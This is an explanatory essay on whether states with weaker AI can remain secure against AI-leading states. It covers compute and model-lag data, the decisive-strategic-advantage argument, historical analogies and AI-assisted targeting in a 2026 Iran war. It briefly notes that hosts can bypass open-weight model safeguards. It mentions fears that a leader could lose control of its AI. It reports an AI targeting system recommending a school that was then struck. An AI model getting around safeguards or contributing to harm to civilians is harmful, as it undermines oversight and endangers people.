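# Could humans remain secure against states with much stronger AI capabilities?

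## What the question asks and how unequal states are in AI today

An AI capability gap is a difference in the artificial intelligence that two states can build, obtain and use. States have always differed in wealth, population and weapons, and many weak ones have stayed independent for a long time. AI changes this old problem because one technology now affects weapons design, hacking, scientific research, industry and the work of government. If one state pulled far ahead, the people of other states might lose the means to defend themselves or to compete. How likely that is remains very uncertain. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from the American AI developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security experts about what to expect, and none expressed confidence that they could predict it.

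The answer depends on what "secure" means. At a minimum, it means that a people can survive without another state killing, starving or expelling them. It may also mean that they keep governing themselves, under leaders and laws they choose, and that their government can refuse when another state demands territory, a military base or a change in trade policy.

A people can survive without governing themselves, as the Japanese did between 1945 and 1952, when American generals held final authority over the government in Tokyo. A state can also govern itself and still find that refusing some demands would do it too much harm. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the United Arab Emirates, which runs its own affairs, had to accept American export conditions and limits on its dealings with China in return for close AI cooperation with Washington. States often make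 such bargains, but a state that could not keep its banks and power grid safe without foreign AI would have much less bargaining power.

No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, a condition international relations scholars call anarchy. If a company breaks a contract, the other side can sue, and a court can seize the company's assets. A state that breaks a treaty faces nothing comparable, least of all if it is one of the five that can veto action by the UN Security Council. A weaker state therefore has to consider what a stronger one would lose by breaking its word.

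Deterrence is one way to make sure that a stronger state would lose something by attacking. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, usually with nuclear weapons as the example, and can work even if the defender can't stop the attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, for instance through air defences, dispersed forces or computer networks with few security flaws. AI could strengthen both kinds of deterrence, but it could also weaken either one without affecting the other. A near-perfect missile shield would weaken the threat of retaliation, while the discovery of many new software flaws would undermine a network's defences.

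### Building, obtaining and using AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can write software, plan and reason across many subjects, unlike models that only recognise faces or steer a missile. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. An intelligence explosion would be rapid, self-reinforcing progress driven by AI doing AI research, which might turn a lead of a few months into a far larger one.

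Developers train a model by using a large network of chips to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over enormous amounts of data. The developer of a closed model keeps those numbers private, and customers use the model over the internet. If the developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. This matters to states because a supplier or its government can cut off access to a closed model at any moment, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that a foreign ministry has already downloaded. An open-weight model's built-in safeguards are also unreliable, because those who host the model themselves can get around them, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

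A state may be weak in AI because it cannot build leading models, because it cannot obtain them, or because it cannot make good use of the ones it has. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare a country that cannot build leading models to one that cannot design and make its own fighter jets. It can buy excellent foreign jets, but it depends on the seller for as long as it flies them. They propose measuring this dependence by dividing the computing power a nation itself controls by all the computing power it can draw on. A country that rents all its computing power would score zero, however much it rents.

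Woodward and Rogoyski call the countries that make frontier models producer states and all others dependent states. In practice, the producers are the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from those two countries. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China.

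France and Canada are near the boundary. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use a threshold from Californian law and call a model "frontier" if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. By published estimates, neither France's Mistral AI nor Canada's Cohere had crossed this threshold by 30 July 2026. The threshold is crude, though, and a model's capabilities are a better guide. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about a seventeenth of the threshold for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, so neither would count as frontier. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative.

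The stronger party could be a bloc rather than a single state, since even the producer states depend on others. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The stronger party could also be a company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These firms have no armies, and they answer to their home government, which in June 2026 showed that it would order a developer to shut out foreigners. But for a small country whose offices and hospitals run on one supplier's model, the supplier's decisions may matter more from day to day than any foreign ministry's.

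### Computing power and the cost of training

Computing power, or "compute", is the easiest part of the gap to measure, because chips cross borders and show up in customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calculates from such records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share higher, at about 90%, but they count only the compute used to develop and run frontier AI.

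AI compute is more unevenly divided by ownership than by location. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" were smuggled into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's compute. An H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert other chips by dividing their peak speed by the H100's, which is a rough guide to how much useful work they do. Chinese firms also rent machines in other countries, which American rules generally allow, and Epoch does not count those in its smuggling figures. China can therefore use more compute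 than the 5% figure includes, though nobody has a firm number for how much more.

Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the European Union plans four or five centres with about 100,000 processors each. Together they would hold fewer processors than Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. Epoch AI also finds that the compute in newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so a country that bought the same amount every year would see its share of new capacity halve every nine months.

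China does better on two other inputs, researchers and electricity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* puts about 37% of the world's top AI researchers in Chinese organisations and 32% in American ones, and China generates twice as much electricity as the United States. The United States leads in private investment, with $109 billion invested in American AI in 2024 against $9.3 billion in China, but these figures omit the Chinese state's heavy spending.

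Almost no other state can afford to build a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on Epoch's finding that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. They estimate that a training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and that a model will cost one to three billion in late 2027. Those last figures rest partly on a consultancy's projections and are less reliable than the historical trend. The training run is also only part of the cost. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and a state would still have to find researchers who know how to use it.

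A determined middle-sized state cannot afford to keep up with new frontier models, but it can afford to build an old one, because better methods halve the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026.

### How many months behind

Analysts usually express the gap between models as a lag, meaning the time since the leading models were as capable as the followers are now. Epoch AI estimates the lag using an index that combines results from many tests into one number. CAISI runs its own tests and looks for the earlier American model whose performance a Chinese model matches.

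| Source | Comparison | Data up to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models against best American models | December 2025 | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models against best closed models | May 2026 | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) against the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
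| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) against earlier American models | July 2026 | About 6 months |

These numbers are less exact than they look. Companies release models weeks or months apart, and two models rarely get the same score, so the analyst has to choose what to count from. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three options, which are the leader's model just above the follower's score, the one just below it, or a smooth curve through all of them. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi was therefore more than eight months behind if we count from GPT-5, but five months behind if we count from Gemini. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi runs from 148 to 159, which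 includes the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released the same week as Kimi.

Some sources report no meaningful gap. Stanford HAI concluded in April 2026 that the distance between top American and Chinese models had closed almost completely, and Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) gives the underlying figure, an American lead of 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the lead at around 3% in October. These figures are weaker evidence than the time lags because they measure differences in scores, and the size of those differences depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 got 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 got 100%, which left little room for a gap to appear. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming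 language, GLM-5.2 got 42% and GPT-5.5 got 78%.

All four lags in the table predate Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), that model contradicted the common estimate of a six-to-twelve-month lag when it appeared in July and beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of web programming. But by late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a lag of up to nine months, and blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of a better one. Four to nine months seems a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026. It may understate the gap between the models the two governments could use, because CAISI's DeepSeek comparison covers only publicly released models, and a company may have better ones in-house.

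A dependent state cannot train a model like Kimi K3, but it can download one. The models it uses may therefore be only a few months behind the leading ones, provided that Chinese firms keep publishing their best work and the state has the hardware to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

The states that lead in developing AI don't always lead in using it. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the spread of AI through an economy as fairly independent of who develops it. It cites a Microsoft estimate of how many people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which placed the United Arab Emirates and Singapore near the top and the United States twenty-fourth. However, the number of people who use chatbots is a poor guide to whether an army or a ministry has changed how it works, and institutions seem to be slower to change than individuals. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary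 of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the organisation absorbs it, and likened the problem to sitting down to a feast with your jaw wired shut. Businesses have similar trouble. In a European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand firms in late 2025, 27% did not use AI and only 7% used it significantly. The obstacle firms named most often was a lack of skills.

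## The argument that a large AI lead would be decisive

The worry is that a large lead in AI, probably in superintelligence, would let one state rule the others. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Few people think a lead of four to nine months at today's level of AI would be enough. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the possible result of a large lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead, in technology and other things, large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces how the idea moved from Bostrom's book into American policy debates, mostly in 2024. That year a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

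Bostrom's definition concerns what the holder could do, whether or not it does it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a state as having a decisive strategic advantage if it can get the outcomes it wants in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. This definition is stricter about time, since a state that could beat everyone this year but would lose its edge within five years might meet Bostrom's definition but not this one. It is looser about domination, since a state that always gets its way does not have to govern anyone.

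Several lesser advantages are easy to confuse with a decisive one. Military superiority means a state would probably win a war, perhaps with terrible losses. Hegemony means one state sets most of the rules and most others go along, though they can refuse. France refused to join the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and suffered little for it. A temporary lead is one that others can expect to close. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry also notes that being able to destroy a country falls well short of being able to rule it. Russia, for example, could destroy every city in Poland but cannot choose Poland's government.

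### Four premises

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted experts' public statements into three groups. One group, which they call the dominance doctrine, expects the first state to build superintelligence to overpower the rest. Another expects humans to lose control of such systems, and the last expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning relations between states. The dominance argument needs four things to be true:

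1. The gap between the leader and everyone else can become large and stay large.
2. The leader can turn the gap into weapons, or other means of pressure, that the weaker side cannot match.
3. The things that protect weak states now, such as nuclear weapons, allies, distance and popular resistance, stop working.
4. The leader uses its advantage.

The argument that an AI lead would last depends on an intelligence explosion, in which a rival that started slightly later would fall further behind every month. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote the best-known version of this argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that a lead of only months could then be decisive. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, warn that people on both sides of this debate often rely on intuition and fail to distinguish early gains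 that fade from advantages that reinforce themselves.

Aschenbrenner imagines perhaps a billion automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that speed, the armies of 1914 would have had supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles before 1920. He expects existing defenses, including nuclear deterrents, to fail too. Better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Patell and Guest doubt that nuclear deterrence would fail, because the leader would have to reduce the damage it expected from retaliation to a level it could bear, and a series of demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

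The argument also assumes that the leader can control its own AI, which people who fear human extinction deny. Even if a decisive AI is possible, a given country may not be able to build it soon. Mateusz treats possibility and timing as separate claims because the longer a programme takes, the more chances there are for accidents and surprises to determine who builds it first.

### When only some of the premises hold

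If the gap is large but short-lived, weaker states have to hold out until they catch up, and the leader has a reason to act before then. If the gap lasts but produces no weapons that others can't match, the leader becomes much richer, and the others have more to fear from dependence than from invasion. If such weapons appear but nuclear retaliation still works, the leader has superiority over its nuclear-armed rivals and may come close to dominating everyone else.

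Mateusz describes an in-between result in which the United States could eventually win a war against China and its partners but would take sizeable losses. It would bargain from a stronger position but still have to compromise. Or neither country might pull ahead, and both would end the race facing each other with much more dangerous weapons than they started with.

If instead the leader is unwilling to act but every other part of the argument holds, the weaker states would survive only as long as the leader wanted them to, and they would find it hard to refuse the leader anything important.

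A country can be unsafe even if no state can dominate the world, since a state that can't overpower China may still be able to overpower a neighbour. For a country with no nuclear weapons, no strong allies and a powerful enemy next door, most of the argument's premises can hold even without AI.

### Omdurman, 1898

On 2 September 1898, about 25,800 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers under Herbert Kitchener fought up to 50,000 men of the Mahdist state, which had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. Kitchener had machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile. The battle lasted five hours. Winston Churchill, who fought in it as a young cavalry officer, put the Mahdist dead at more than 9,000 in *The River War*. Later estimates are nearer 12,000. Kitchener lost about 48 men, so roughly two hundred Mahdists died for each soldier on the British side.

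The two armies were extremely unequal, but weapons were not the only reason Kitchener won. The Mahdist ruler, the Khalifa, sent his men across an open plain in daylight. Churchill blamed this plan on an extraordinary misjudgement of modern firepower. Kitchener's generals then hurried to reach the city before the enemy could get back to it, because fighting among houses would have been much harder. At least 20,000 Mahdists escaped, and the war went on until November 1899, when British-led troops killed the Khalifa. In 1883, the Mahdists had wiped out an Egyptian army led by a British general and equipped with modern rifles and artillery.

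Britain was far stronger than the Mahdist state throughout that state's existence, but for most of those years it left Sudan alone. It invaded in 1896, when ministers decided that protecting the Suez Canal and Britain's position in Egypt was worth the expense. Britain's aims had changed, while the Mahdists had lost no important protection. Britain went on to run Sudan, nominally together with Egypt, until 1956. It did so very cheaply, with a Sudan Political Service that recruited only about 400 men in its entire history.

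### The Gulf War, 1991

Aschenbrenner uses a more recent example, the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, out of Kuwait in a ground war of a hundred hours. He cites 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He attributes this to a lead of twenty to thirty years in technology such as guided bombs, stealth and night sights, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage.

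Technology explains less of the result than he thinks. *Victory Misunderstood*, by the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996), counts 240 dead among 795,000 coalition troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. But coalition units with old equipment did about as well as units with new equipment. The US Marines mainly used 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army, even though their opponents included armoured divisions that fought back. Bombing had not already decided the outcome either, since about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived it.

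Biddle concludes that Iraqi mistakes and coalition technology multiplied each other's effects. Republican Guard units piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and gave their main positions little warning of an attack. As a result, American gunners could shoot almost as well as they did on a test range. Even the best published prewar forecast of coalition losses was three times too high, but Biddle argues that against a more skilled enemy, losses would probably have reached or exceeded the forecasts. He still thinks the technology mattered, because many earlier armies had fought as badly as Iraq's without losing so lopsidedly.

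This is encouraging for a weak state with a good army, but less so if AI also supplies the skill, by planning operations, training crews and noticing an enemy's errors faster than human officers can. A lead in AI could then widen the gaps in both technology and skill that proved damaging in 1991.

After the coalition won in 1991, President George H. W. Bush left Saddam Hussein in power, partly because the UN had authorised only the liberation of Kuwait and partly because he did not want to occupy Iraq. In 2003 his son, President George W. Bush, invaded and overthrew Saddam's government in about three weeks. Iraq's army was weaker by then, but it probably could not have held Baghdad in 1991 either. Like the Mahdists, Saddam had kept his state for years largely because a stronger power chose not to take it.

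### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. It had few bombs for most of that time. Official figures give 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In mid-1948, a large crew needed about two days to assemble each bomb, and only about thirty bombers could carry them.

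The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, from blockading West Berlin, where more than two million people lived. In June 1948 he cut the road, rail and canal links to the city. President Harry Truman supplied it by air for almost a year and moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. American nuclear weapons may be one reason why his forces never shot down the transport planes.

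Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Truman rejected preventive war. He and his advisers had moral objections and doubted that it would work. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not make the Soviet government surrender. The Soviet Union had kept fighting Germany in a war that killed about 27 million of its people. Its army might also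 have responded to an atomic attack by overrunning much of Western Europe.

American leaders in these years did not think they had a decisive weapon, so their restraint is weak evidence about what a state with one would do. The case is better evidence about how leads end. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, recounts how aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the test, and how some senior officials still refused to believe that the monopoly was over. There is no comparable way to detect superintelligence, so a leading state might not know that it had a decisive advantage, and its rivals might fear one that did not exist.

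### Would the leader use its advantage?

Fear of losing the lead is probably the strongest motive. According to Amadori and colleagues, a state with a decisive advantage could use threats or war to force all other AI programmes to stop, which would make its position permanent. Some supporters of the dominance doctrine hope for a gentler version. Aschenbrenner would have the United States wait until it was clearly winning, then offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology. But China would give up its best chance of catching up in exchange for a promise that it could no longer punish the United States for breaking. The deal would also leave China much less able to refuse later demands.

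Greed is harder to judge as a motive for conquest. If machines do most of the work, a conquered population adds little to the conqueror's wealth, which removes one old reason for conquest but also a reason to keep that population alive and healthy. Its land, minerals and energy might still add a lot.

A state with a large lead may want nothing from a weaker people. Mateusz gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where tens to hundreds of people live with Stone Age technology and attack anyone who lands. He argues that even an enormous technological gap does not let the stronger side impose its will without doing unacceptable moral harm. The island is a better example of indifference. India could quickly take it but would gain nothing by doing so and forbids visits, whereas most countries have more that others want.

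Good intentions can also change. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would never resort to "trampling", their word for an attack on another country's survival. A country's decision-makers change, and so do the aims of those who stay. Nobody in government has ever held this much power, so rivals might reasonably assume the worst about how it would change the people who got it. Even sincere pledges of restraint are therefore hard to believe.

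Voters are a weak safeguard. Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Voters tend to turn against wars that kill many of their own soldiers, but in Aschenbrenner's scenario the leading country wins without significant casualties. He also points out that a robotic army could obey one person perfectly, so nobody could count on soldiers to refuse an order. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing to superintelligence would itself undermine liberal democracy. If they are right, domestic checks on the leading country's government would weaken just when other countries most needed them.

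The difficulty of ruling other people is a more solid obstacle. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that even if AGI produced a "wonder weapon" that won battles outright, the winner would still struggle to get the political result it wanted. Lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. It had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan at the peak and stayed for twenty years, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

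Weisiger does not expect AI propaganda to solve this problem, because no message is clever enough to turn people against their core interests. He thinks it would probably make things worse, since people who suspected a foreign AI had written the messages would resist harder. Even a reliable nuclear monopoly, which he considers highly unlikely, might not settle everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

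This is the best argument against the fourth premise, but cheap machines could weaken it. Occupations are expensive mainly because they need many soldiers and police, who get tired, make enemies and die. If cheap machines could watch and police a hostile city, Afghanistan would be a poor guide to the cost, and Sudan, which Britain governed with a few hundred officials, might be a better one. No army has yet shown that machines can do this.

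The other weakness is that an occupier's failure does not make the occupied people safe. The United States failed to build the states it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq, but the wars still overthrew both governments and killed hundreds of thousands of people. A state with a large AI lead might also have aims that need no occupation, such as gaining a military base or a strip of territory, or ending another country's AI programme. It could pursue these by threatening power stations or ports, and the prospect of a long insurgency would do little to deter it.

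## How an AI lead becomes military strength

To win a war, even a state with better AI has to find the enemy's forces, choose which to attack and plan the attacks. It also needs enough weapons, people trained to use them and hold any ground they take, and a political goal that force can achieve. AI can make one part of this much faster without speeding up the rest. An air force that can pick a thousand targets an hour gains little from that speed if it has only fifty missiles.

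So far AI has mostly changed the early steps. Sensing means turning satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals into a list of what is where. Machines do this far faster than people, but not always more accurately. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the main American targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since. The gains in planning are clearer. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, officers using Maven can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program, in minutes rather than hours or days.

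AI has done much less for weapons production. CNN reported that in the twelve-day war of June 2025, American forces fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles. That was about a quarter of the stock, and the United States had received only eleven new ones the year before. Making more requires factories, suppliers and rocket motors.

### Why some armies absorb new technology better

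In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz tries to explain why some states adopt a new way of fighting and others don't. According to his adoption-capacity theory, this depends on how much money and organisational change the new method requires. The financial cost depends on factors such as the price of each weapon and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational change is how much a force has to alter its training, its careers and its idea of what it is for. Horowitz expects this change to be easier for organisations that spend more on experiments and define their main task broadly, and harder for old ones, where many people have a stake in the existing methods.

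If an innovation is expensive but fits easily into existing forces, rich states adopt it and pull further ahead. If it is cheap but disrupts how existing forces work, newcomers can overtake established powers. Britain had the first true aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy used carriers largely to support battleships, and by 1941 Japan and the United States were better at carrier warfare. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet the Provisional IRA, which already had well-practised methods, never adopted it, while several younger groups did.

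AI is unusual because its costs vary so much. An open-weight model is free to download, but using it in war requires expensive satellites, secure networks and chips, as well as large organisational changes. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* attributes American skill with AI targeting to decades of investment in infrastructure and trained people, so a small state can't match that skill just by downloading a model. But the leader can also be slow to adapt, a point Richard Danzig made to Pruet and colleagues.

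Biddle's broader theory concerns how an army uses its weapons, which he calls force employment. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that armies had worked out how to survive modern firepower by 1918. Soldiers spread out, hide, use the terrain and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve. In March 1918, German infantry using such methods advanced about forty miles through British lines on a front that had barely moved in three years, although their weapons were no better than those of the British.

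In Biddle's account, new technology mainly raises the penalty for staying exposed and matters much less against an army that hides well. AI threatens this conclusion more than guided bombs did, because it could stop hiding from working. If cheap sensors and good software could reliably spot a camouflaged squad in a wood, skilled troops would lose much of their protection.

### The war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The two sides were very unequal in AI, since Iran had no frontier developer and the United States had put a frontier model inside its targeting system, the Maven Smart System. Maven, built by the American company Palantir, combines video, radar, signals intelligence and older databases in one display. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites the Washington Post's sources, who said that Maven,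 working with Anthropic's Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The count reached 13,000 after one month, according to O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek report, or by 9 April, nearly six weeks in, according to Vision of Humanity. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the United States and several other countries had used AI in targeting for years. But no earlier American precision bombing had matched the pace of these strikes.

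The pace did not bring a settlement. By July, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The targeting systems produce as many good targets as they can, but they do not test whether hitting those targets will make the enemy give in.

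Iran hit back where its opponents were easier to hurt, firing missiles and drones at American bases, the Gulf states and ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. *The Iran War* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, also lists AI infrastructure in the Gulf as a target. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how cheap strikes on economically vital sites raised the cost of continuing the war, and notes that this strategy was not new. In the strait, Iran only had to make shipowners and insurers afraid of sending tankers through, which it could do without defeating the US Navy.

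The two governments signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but by late November talks had stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes, though far fewer than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December reports that more tankers had been attacked and that an Iranian official insisted seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable. American forces had just destroyed a second mine-laying sea drone in a week. The United States now relies heavily on blockading Iranian ports, one of the oldest methods in naval war, and has turned back at least 163 vessels. President Donald Trump says the blockade is choking Iran's economy so well that he needs neither a deal nor more bombing.

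It is hard to tell how far Iran has closed the strait. O'Connor writes that few tankers still risk the passage, but the American military says it has guided out more than 4,000 commercial ships in recent months, carrying two billion barrels of oil. At prewar rates, that much oil would take about a hundred days to ship.

Iran's government has survived and can still refuse American demands. In that sense, Iran has been more secure than the difference in technology would suggest. But its people were not safe from being killed by a stronger state. Vision of Humanity cites a count by the Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based monitoring group, of more than 1,700 civilian deaths.

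The failure in Iran does not surprise John Arquilla, an American defence analyst. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay for Noema, he argues that bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war by itself, with or without AI. American bombers flattened North Korean cities in a war that ended in a draw, and dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany in a war the United States lost. This history makes it hard to blame AI for the failure, but it also suggests that AI did not fix an old weakness of air power. Marc Gustafson, a former director of the White House Situation Room, and Justin Kosslyn recall in a New York Times essay, summarised by the Turkish outlet Harici, that planners expected an eventual ground operation in every scenario, because Iran's mountains are so good for hiding things. The campaign was fought mainly from the air, so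 it is a poor test of what AI could do for an invading army.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The United Nations counted 157 dead (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), more than 120 of them children (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026).

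According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building itself. The mission rejected the explanation that the missiles had been meant for the military site next door, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the forces had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. If the mission is right, the missiles were accurate and the mistake was in the choice of target.

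The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, but officials have described parts of it to reporters. According to a Los Angeles Times account relayed by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed, and computer systems did not exchange information. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's list of causes, which includes outdated imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI, and say that recent satellite photographs showed new walls and a separate entrance, which reviewers working from old information would not have known about.

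These accounts are less contradictory than they seem. If Maven proposed a building as a target based on old data and nobody checked a recent photograph, both the software and its users failed. Arquilla calculates that at 500 targets a day, each target would get just under three minutes of attention. His calculation assumes that the whole command reviews one target at a time, but many teams work at once, so the real figure was probably higher. Even so, officers approving strikes at that rate have little time to question the list of targets.

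Minab is also evidence about organisational capacity. During 2025 the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 people to nine, according to The Intercept (2026). After the strike, commanders put off ordering a standard review of all the relevant intelligence for months, CNN's Zachary Cohen reports. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. An army that doesn't examine its errors will keep making them, and AI lets it make them faster. Better technology therefore does not make people in a weaker state safer from an attacker's mistakes.

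### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has about a quarter of Russia's population and an economy about a tenth the size, and has been fighting a full-scale invasion since February 2022. Its most important weapon is now the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from its camera. The Ukrainian defence ministry bought about 1.5 million FPVs in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025 for roughly $2.6 billion, or just under $600 each.

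The British analysts Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, often because Russian jamming cut the radio link. Even so, they estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Small drones can do this much damage despite frequent misses because they are cheap enough to use in large numbers.

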